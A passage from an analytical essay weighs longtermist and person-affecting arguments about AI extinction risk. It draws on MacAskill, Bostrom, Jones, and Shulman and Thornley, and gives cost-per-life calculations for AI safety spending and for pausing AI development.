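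A longtermist could make the limits on harming people absolute, but would then have to say that nobody may kill one innocent person even to save everyone else. A more promising answer is that only people who will exist have a claim to be saved. Merely possible people could count when a donor chooses between charities, but not when someone decides whether to override another person's rights. This answer uses the total view to rank outcomes and borrows from person-affecting views to limit what people may do to each other.

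MacAskill argues on practical grounds that people who think a crime will save the world are usually wrong. Their crimes can also backfire by starting wars or discrediting a cause, which makes extinction more likely. A larger future therefore magnifies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit, and gives no reason by itself to commit the crime. If the only risk were that the crime achieved nothing, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives would seem enough to justify it. The argument's weakness is that it relies on people doubting their own judgment, so it won't persuade someone who is sure they are the exception.

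MacAskill's own record shows how such limits can shift. He once argued that the harm done by a lucrative career was morally irrelevant, because someone else would take the job anyway. He compared a banker who gives to charity with Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis while saving 1,200 Jews. Srinivasan reports that by 2015 MacAskill had stopped recommending the parts of banking that he thought did direct harm, after he and his colleagues conceded that it was difficult to know what would happen if a person turned the job down. This was a better conclusion, but he reached it by revising a forecast, whereas Srinivasan thinks people should refuse such work even if the good effects outweigh the bad, because it matters what they do with their own lives.

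### Bankman-Fried and the record of conduct

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. In 2012 MacAskill had advised Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn a lot of money and give it away, and he later joined other longtermists in advising FTX's charitable fund. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Soon after the bankruptcy, an essay in Salon (2022) warned that longtermism could "justify" actions much worse than fraud.

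Some evidence suggests that his philosophy mattered. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think that rules against lying and stealing fitted within utilitarianism. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. He was willing to take it, with a caveat about how the worlds interacted, and was open to playing repeatedly. After ten rounds of double or nothing at those odds, the expected number of Earths is about 1.2, but the chance that any are left is about one in 840. But after the collapse, he told a Vox reporter that his talk of ethics had been largely a front.

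So it is hard to say whether he sincerely believed in maximising the good or was a fraudster who only claimed to. Even if he was sincere, the testimony concerns utilitarianism, and a utilitarian who cared only about malaria could have reasoned in the same way. One case also can't show that longtermists in finance commit fraud more often than their competitors. But it does show that someone close to the movement's leaders could ignore the limits they endorsed, and that the leaders did little to stop him. According to Crary, effective altruists had raised concerns about his conduct years before the collapse. Longtermist causes also lost money and trust because of the fraud, much as one would expect from MacAskill's practical argument. Crary considers the case "a sideshow", because she objects to what longtermists do when they obey the law.

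On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

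### Emergencies without longtermism

Governments have often used danger to living people to justify extreme measures, without needing to count future generations. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, allowing it to detain migrants indefinitely. The threat of nuclear war led it to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Emergency powers also don't reliably save lives. In one study of natural disasters that they cite, more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

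Dropping longtermism doesn't make it safe to maximise lives saved with no limits on the means. Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today, and simply adds up lives, could still justify killing a thousand of them to reduce the probability of extinction by more than one in eight million.

In a 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky made one of the most notorious proposals in the AI debate. He argued that governments should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He also wrote that if anyone builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects everyone on Earth to die shortly afterwards. Here too, anyone who believes that prediction can reach his conclusion by considering only people alive now.

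But longtermism does change how much harm the calculation can justify. Suppose an airstrike would remove a 5 per cent risk of extinction, but might start a nuclear war that kills five billion people, after which humanity recovers. If only living people count, removing the risk saves 400 million lives in expectation, so the strike is worth it only if the chance of war is below 8 per cent. If the calculation also includes 10¹⁶ future lives, the strike is worth it even if war is certain. A longtermist could object that the war might lead to extinction, but their case against killing five billion people would then depend on an estimate of that chance.

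The two kinds of emergency also differ in who can consent. When the danger is to living people, the people burdened by a drastic measure are mostly the people it is meant to protect. They can vote on it, give it an expiry date and repeal it if the danger passes. Future people can do none of this, so others have to say what they would want. The danger to them may also last for centuries.

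## The case for restraint if only living people count

Extinction would kill the about eight billion people alive today. Some people who worry about AI think this is reason enough to act, whatever anyone owes to future generations, and that appealing to longtermism only makes their case harder to accept.

### Leaving out the year 30,000

Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, complained that effective altruists often introduced AI risk by asking people how much they cared about descendants in the year 30,000. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. On that timeline, he wrote, unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". Most of the pandemic and nuclear projects that longtermists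 funded also aimed to prevent disasters within ten to thirty years.

Alexander looked for a case in which counting future people would change the decision, and he had to build an artificial one. In it, someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the living is indifferent, while a longtermist takes the chance of preventing the war. But nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, and Alexander thought such conflicts almost never come up in practice. He allowed that longtermists might care more about slightly faster economic growth or gradual changes in people's values, because the benefits build up over centuries.

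Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar argument two months earlier in *Post 45* (2022). He is sceptical of total utilitarianism, has some sympathy for person-affecting views and doesn't really consider himself a longtermist. He thinks that at least a 1 per cent chance of AI causing extinction within his lifetime could justify most of what effective altruists do about extinction, and so could at least a 0.1 per cent chance of biological threats causing it. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 per cent.

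A 1 per cent chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, would take more than 130 years to kill as many. Nanda adds that people don't have to maximise expected value to take such a risk seriously, since they already insist that the chance of disaster from bridges and planes be far below 0.1 per cent. The fanaticism objection has little force against probabilities this large.

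But Nanda's thresholds cover only the size of the danger and not how much anyone can reduce it. If nobody knows how to lower a 1 per cent risk, donors have nothing to fund. He also concedes that a reasonable person could accept his argument and still think that climate change, global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem.

### MacAskill's reply

In a comment on Alexander's post, William MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do far more to prevent global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he called the agreement between longtermists and other people "a very fragile state of affairs" that could end as more money went into reducing the risks or as the evidence changed.

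MacAskill prefers to promote the goals he believes in, because people who have only learned to favour one means may stick with it when it no longer serves the goal. Someone who cuts back on meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to provide the same amount of meat.

He thought a campaign focused only on preventing extinction could go wrong in a similar way. People might succeed in controlling AI and then use it to make bad values permanent, which he thought accounted for a large share of the value the future could lose. If AI progress slowed and the danger seemed to recede, supporters who had joined for their own safety might leave. Others might learn how much AI could do for them, decide that the risk was small by comparison, and try to speed up AI development.

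Progress has not slowed since he wrote, so nobody knows whether those supporters would leave. His last worry is harder to dismiss, because it follows directly from caring only about people alive now. MacAskill also doubted that Alexander's pitch was more persuasive. In message tests he cited, appeals to the long-term future did about as well with the educated public as appeals to existential risk, and AI ranked last among about ten threats people wanted their government to prepare for.

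### What $10 billion would buy

Suppose that a measure costs $10 billion and lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, it averts

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8 million expected deaths,

at $1,250 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell publishes comparable figures for the best health programmes it has found. In GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, the cost of saving a life runs from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. The AI measure would be about three to four times as cost-effective.

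If the same $10 billion lowers the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, it averts 80,000 expected deaths at $125,000 each. Any of the four top charities would then do more than twenty times as much good with the money. To match them, the measure would have to cut the risk by 0.023 to 0.036 percentage points, and no one can detect a change that small in the probability of an event that has never happened.

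Governments use a much less demanding standard. Their cost-benefit analyses use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to avert one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses with a 2025 base year. The weaker version of the measure costs $125,000 a life, less than a hundredth as much. Even if the US government paid the full cost and counted only its 330 million citizens, it would avert 3,300 expected deaths at about $3 million each.

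So the same measure can be a good use of a government's money even if it is a bad use of a donor's, because most governments spend mainly on their own citizens. A government that valued all lives equally would buy malaria nets first.

The comparison with charities is rough in other ways. The charities could not absorb $10 billion at these prices. GiveWell directed around $124 million to its four top charities in 2025, about an eightieth of the $10 billion, and GiveWell (2026) planned at least $500 million in grants of all kinds for 2026. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has since raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. On the other hand, these charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of extinction would.

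### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley make the most detailed case of this kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They ask whether the US government should spend more on preventing global catastrophes, defined as events that kill at least five billion people, if it uses the same test it applies to road safety or pollution.

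They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. If a catastrophe kills five billion of nine billion people, a given American has a 5/9 chance of dying in it. The average American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

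Shulman and Thornley then list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that together these measures cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. For a population of 330 million, that saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

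The table compares this cautious version with one that uses the inputs they find more reasonable.

| Input or result | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

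About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. On the cautious estimate, their share of the benefit is $517 billion, so the programme is worth its cost even without counting people abroad or not yet born.

The weakest input is the assumed cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, which seems fair for a programme of that size, but the estimate is a judgment that no measurement supports. If the true cut is below about 0.06 percentage points, the cautious version fails.

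Their result also supports less spending on AI than it may seem to, because most of the money would go to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They think the pandemic spending is justified even if no future pandemic is worse than Covid-19. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Someone who thinks AI takeover is impossible could therefore accept most of the programme. On its own, the $10 billion for AI would pass the cautious test if it cut the risk of catastrophe over the decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

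Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should want governments to use this test and go no further, because the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that accepted that argument would cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation, and voters would vote it out. They also think going further would achieve little. If an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 per cent chance of ending in existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories might halve the chance of an escape, and better monitoring might halve the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

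If citizens want to do more for distant generations, they can pay for it as they pay for wilderness they will never visit. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which the two think is enough for extensive refuges.

### Why putting extinction first may still need future people

Other effective altruists accept that governments should spend more on these risks for the sake of people alive now. But they think someone deciding where to give or what career to pursue should compare AI safety with the best alternative, and that a threshold of $14.2 million per life saved is far too lenient for that decision.

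Some prominent estimates fail the harder test. If Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme removes a hundredth of Ord's 3 per cent biological risk, it averts 2.4 million expected deaths among eight billion people, at about $104,000 each. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI also fail. Removing a hundredth of their 0.1 per cent risk for $1 billion averts 80,000 expected deaths among living people, at $12,500 each. That is about three times their figure for averting a death with malaria nets, so on their assumptions the AI spending is more cost-effective than nets only if future lives count.

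Alexander estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth 7,000 lives, which health charities could save for $30 million. He thought longtermists could probably do much better than that with $30 million. But $30 million for a one-in-a-million chance is the same rate as $10 billion for a 0.033 percentage point reduction in risk, and it is far from obvious that the typical AI safety project does better.

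Diminishing returns make the ranking less secure as spending grows. Suppose the first percentage point of risk costs $10 billion to remove, and each further point costs ten times as much as the one before.

| Percentage point removed | Cost | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10 billion | $125 |
| Second | $100 billion | $1,250 |
| Third | $1 trillion | $12,500 |

A donor who counts only living people should pay for the first two points and then switch to malaria nets. They might switch earlier if they also care about animals, because by some rough estimates the best animal charities do several times as much good per dollar as the best health charities. A longtermist would keep paying much longer. This is what MacAskill meant when he said that more money could end the agreement.

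Counting only living people also changes which disasters matter most. By Ord's estimates, a full-scale nuclear war this century is fifty times as likely as one that causes an existential catastrophe. Someone who counts only living people should worry about any full-scale nuclear war and care little about refuges that would save a few thousand survivors. The importance of AI takeover changes less, because in the usual scenario it kills either nearly everyone or nearly no one.

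Timing also matters more if only living people count. A catastrophe in ten years would kill most of the people alive today, but by 2100 most of them will have died of other causes. This case for restraint therefore depends on powerful AI arriving fairly soon, while a longtermist could worry almost as much about AI built in the next century.

### How likely a catastrophe is, and how much policy can change that

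If future generations aren't counted, the argument depends mainly on the probability of catastrophe and the share of that risk a policy removes. There is much more evidence about the probability than about the share, but it consists of expert opinion.

In September 2026 AI Impacts published answers it had collected from AI researchers in December 2024. The median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean was 18.3 per cent, and about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 per cent. In the group's 2023 survey, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

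Only about 10 per cent of the people invited to take the survey replied, and those most interested in the subject may have been more likely to. The survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The question covers outcomes in which humans lose power but survive, so multiplying the 10 per cent estimate by eight billion overstates the expected deaths. Wording also strongly affects the answers to this kind of survey. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when machines could automate every occupation.

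Individual estimates of the risk in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with current and former laboratory staff, gives Geoffrey Irving's estimate as about one in two and Nanda's as at least 10 per cent. The interviews' organisers admit that their sample is unrepresentative.

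Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that a 10 per cent chance within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Thorstad's objections to the theory behind AI takeover are a reason to lower the estimate, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after the survey, is a reason to raise it, but neither comes close to establishing a number.

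None of these estimates covers how much a policy would help, which matters as much as the probability. The table shows this by giving the cost of averting one expected death, anywhere in the world, with a $10 billion measure.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Measure removes 0.1 per cent of the risk | Removes 1 per cent | Removes 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent (LeCun's upper limit) | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | $125,000 |
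| 1 per cent (Nanda's minimum in 2022) | $125,000 | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| 10 per cent (median in the 2024 survey) | $12,500 | $1,250 | $125 |
| 50 per cent (Irving) | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |

A measure that cuts a 1 per cent risk by a tenth is worth as much as one that cuts a 10 per cent risk by a hundredth, because both reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. So someone who accepts the survey's median can still think AI safety spending is poor value if they doubt that it works. The table also leaves out measures that backfire, which would lead to more deaths however little they cost.

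### Acting, pausing and putting AI first

It takes much less to show that AI risk is worth acting on than to justify a pause or to show that the risk matters more than everything else. People on both sides often treat these three conclusions as one.

The case for acting is strong even if only living people count. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, if AI carries a 1 per cent risk over the next decade, spending $10 billion of public money is justified if it removes about one part in 650 of that risk. To reject this, a critic has to believe either that the risk is far below 1 per cent or that research and oversight achieve almost nothing. LeCun's estimate of 0.01 per cent would be low enough. Even if all of that risk fell within the decade, the spending would have to remove more than 15 per cent of it, which is a lot to expect.

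A pause would cost far more, so the risk must be higher to justify it. Suppose a pause costs the United States $1 trillion. If the risk is 10 per cent and the pause eliminates a hundredth of that risk, it averts 330,000 expected American deaths at about $3 million each, well below the Department of Transportation's figure. If the risk is 0.01 per cent, even eliminating it entirely would avert only 33,000 expected deaths, at about $30 million each. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

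A pause that only one country observed might remove very little of the risk. The official value of a life is a poor guide to very large changes in risk. At $14.2 million per life, removing a 10 per cent chance of death for every American would be worth about $470 trillion, which is more than ten times what the country produces in a year and more than anyone can pay. Anyone who counts only living people also has to subtract the lives that faster progress would have saved from the benefits of a pause.

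Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost four in ten of the 103 AI researchers polled in October 2026 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About three in ten thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

Future people matter most to the argument for putting AI ahead of every other cause. Someone who counts only the living can rank AI first if they think the risk is several per cent, will arrive within a few decades, and can still be reduced cheaply. As the cheap ways to reduce it run out, health charities become as cost-effective. Counting future people can then put AI back in first place, even without assuming there will be trillions of them. Removing the third percentage point in the example above costs $12,500 per living person saved. If humanity's survival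 is worth four times as much as the lives of everyone now alive, that falls to about $3,100, less than any of GiveWell's top charities spends to save a life.

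## How contesting the premise changes the case for delay

A pause can cost money, and it can also lead to deaths if advanced AI would have produced cures for cancer or ageing sooner. A longtermist can almost ignore these deaths, as Bostrom argued in 2003, but someone who counts only people alive now can't. Critics who reject longtermism may therefore weaken the case for a long pause. That would be a problem for Torres, who by Brennan's account wants a moratorium that might be permanent.

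### The surgery argument

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a very different result from Bostrom's 2003 paper because it leaves out future generations. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. He thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is wrong. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine changes a great deal.

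He supposes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. For someone who has 40 years left and would have L left if all went well, the threshold is 1 − 40/L. If AI only improved medicine somewhat and L were 45, that person should accept a risk of death below 11 per cent. The threshold is 33 per cent if L is 60, and 96 per cent if L is 1,000. If only life expectancy mattered, even five extra years would justify slightly more than the 10 per cent risk that the median researcher gave in the AI Impacts survey.

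### What a year of waiting has to achieve

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want a pause are asking for time to make AI safer. Suppose that success would end ageing and that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. About 0.75 per cent of living people die each year. If developers launch now, each living person has an 80 per cent chance of a very long life. If they wait a year, only 99.25 per cent of those people will still be alive, so to leave them no worse off on average the chance of a safe launch has to rise to

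0.80 ÷ 0.9925 = 80.6 per cent.

The delay pays only if it cuts the risk by about 0.6 percentage points.

On the longtermist calculation, almost any reduction in risk justifies a year's delay. About 62 million people die each year, and the delay would deprive about 50 million of them, or 80 per cent, of long lives. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, reducing the risk by half a millionth of a percentage point would make up for that loss.

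For a longtermist, the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the risk of launching AGI, and finds that humanity could rationally accept a launch risk of a few per cent. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more. By Ord's estimates, existential risks other than AI come to about one in fifteen this century, or 0.07 per cent a year. If a successful superintelligence would remove those risks, a longtermist should wait another year only if doing so cuts a 20 per cent AI risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points. If only living people count, the cut has to be about ten times as large.

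Bostrom works out the best delay by assuming that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table shows some of his results. The last column applies his formula to the actual death rate.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5 per cent | Starting risk 20 per cent | Starting risk 50 per cent | Starting risk 20 per cent, actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
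| 10 per cent | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11 years |
| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |

In Bostrom's model, delays are short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are longest when research moves at an intermediate pace, and when the starting risk is extreme. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the model gives a delay of 35.5 years. If such a risk never falls, the model implies that developers should never launch.

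The last column differs because Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. That constant rate gives people an average of 40 years left, but the actual rate is less than a third as high, since most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. At Bostrom's rate, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts a 20 per cent risk by about two percentage points, which is what 10 per cent progress achieves in the first year. At the actual rate, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6 per cent. The resulting delay of eleven years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But when safety research makes moderate progress, Bostrom's case for a short delay depends largely on his simplified death rate.

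Bostrom also thinks that safety research will go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. In one scenario they already have one, and the risk is 20 per cent. The risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for almost four months, at 25 per cent for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years. If the system is still five years away, he finds that the best policy is one he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers hurry to build the system and pause before releasing it.

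These rates of progress are assumptions, and the policy relies on developers stopping just when they have the most to gain by continuing. Bostrom says the current leader of the race is only a few months ahead. A company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead before the pause ended.

### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each year of use. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to 6 per cent of a year's consumption, less than the 10 per cent gained from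 growth, so society should use it. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent and society should shut AI down immediately.

How long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

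In Jones's other model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest risk society should accept if the alternative is 2 per cent growth without AI.

| γ | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth, death rate halves | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | 93 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 5 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent | 30 per cent |
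| 3 | 2 per cent | 27 per cent | 3 per cent | 27 per cent |

If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of at most 7 per cent. Longer lives justify a much higher risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. So someone who accepts the survey's 10 per cent, and thinks AI will make people rich without making them live much longer, should reject the gamble.

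Jones's model also includes future people, though it discounts their welfare. With γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption from 7 to 3 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, since every later generation would live longer too. This seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. If later generations could have their longer lives after a delay, a longtermist would lose very little by waiting. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024) adds the option of pausing in an extension of the model, also called *The AI Dilemma*. In the version corrected in August 2025, some pause is best in certain cases.

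### Speculative benefits and very long lives

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would end ageing. The table shows what happens if a successful launch has some probability of giving people 1,000 years of life and otherwise leaves them with the 40 they have. The last column again assumes a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe.

| Chance that success ends ageing | Highest risk a person should accept | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
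|---|---|---|
| Certain | 96 per cent | 0.6 points |
| 1 in 10 | 71 per cent | 0.4 points |
| 1 in 100 | 19 per cent | 0.1 points |

Doubt about the benefits of superintelligence makes delay easier to justify. Bender and other critics who consider superintelligence a fantasy can support a ban on developing it without giving up any benefit they expect. But if they also dismiss the danger, they have little reason to campaign for a ban.

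Accepting a 19 per cent risk of death for a one-in-a-hundred chance of living 1,000 years seems absurd. A commenter discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online rationalist forum, similarly objects that Bostrom's reasoning would have had earlier generations gamble everything on remote chances of immortality.

One answer is that people don't value 1,000 years of life 25 times as much as 40. If the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, the highest risk of death worth accepting for 1,000 years instead of 40 falls from 96 to 80 per cent. If a person discounts their own future by 3 per cent a year, it falls to about 30 per cent. This discounting is easier to defend than discounting the lives of later generations, because people can care less about their own distant future without neglecting anyone else.

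Bostrom tests both ideas. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, discounting at 3 per cent lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. If he also assumes that life after success would be twice as good and that extra years gradually lose value, the best delay is 1.1 years. The declining value of extra years makes people more cautious, but in that example they would still launch when the risk is about 18 per cent.

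His models leave out fates worse than death. Another LessWrong commenter thinks a small group might align AI to itself and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In that case, living for 1,400 years would be a reason to avoid the launch.

### Cures without superintelligence

People who want to stop the race to superintelligence often still want AI for medicine. If narrower systems could slow ageing, people would lose much less by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90 per cent, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them could still expect to be alive.

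He doubts that narrower AI would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. But treatments designed by a superintelligence might need trials too. His main calculations also leave out the chance that medicine will improve greatly without superintelligence, which he considers only in separate scenarios. Someone who expects narrower systems to deliver half the medical benefits should count only the other half against the pause.

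### Children and the survival of humanity

People alive today also care about what happens after they die. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a sum of life-years captures neither wish. Bostrom replies that love for children and grandchildren is a reason for a later launch and love for parents and grandparents is a reason for an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. His reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which he says belongs in a separate analysis.

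Even a modest attachment to humanity's future can justify a much longer delay. A commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress a year, they would accept 1,008 expected years instead of 1,120, and the launch would move from 8 months away to 11 years away. This result assumes only that living people care about their successors, as Scheffler argues they do, so it doesn't depend on the total view.

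How much they care is uncertain. Another commenter cites a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction "uniquely bad" when asked in the simplest way. The commenter adds that falling birth rates suggest people care less and less about having descendants. But people may have few children because of housing or work and still be horrified at the thought of being the last generation. Jones's calculation also leaves out this concern, since it treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people's instincts differ, which could lower the risk they would accept.

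### Operating without consent

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but nobody has asked the world's population to agree to superintelligence. Kulveit objects that in Bostrom's version of the surgery analogy, a utilitarian planner schedules the operation and gives the patient's preferences no weight. Bostrom replies that someone can analyse the trade-offs without claiming the right to decide.

That is a fair defence of the paper, but using an average hides how much people's interests conflict. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 80 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should refuse anything above 25 per cent. A launch at a 50 per cent risk would serve the older person by exposing the younger one to a risk they should refuse. Bostrom agrees that the old, sick and poor have more reason to hurry, and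 argues that giving priority to the worst-off supports an earlier launch. Ordinary medical ethics doesn't allow doctors to expose a healthy person to a deadly risk to benefit a dying one.

Killing people also differs morally from failing to save them. Cancer patients who die during a pause die of their disease, whereas the victims of a failed launch die because of what developers did. But a ban uses force against people who might have found a cure, and it affects patients who would gladly have taken the risk. Neither policy could get unanimous consent. The objection therefore bears more on who may decide than on how long to wait. It gives legislatures a claim to make the decision, but it gives companies no right to launch based on their own calculations.

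### If AI successors have welfare

A strict total utilitarian may not favour delay either. If an AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with digital minds that had good lives, their welfare would count as much as anyone's. Some people in effective altruism conclude that the usual longtermist case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species, since it protects human control of the future.

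Suppose that a future run by AI would be worth a fraction a of a future run by humans. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point is worth

10¹⁶ × 0.01 × (1 − a).

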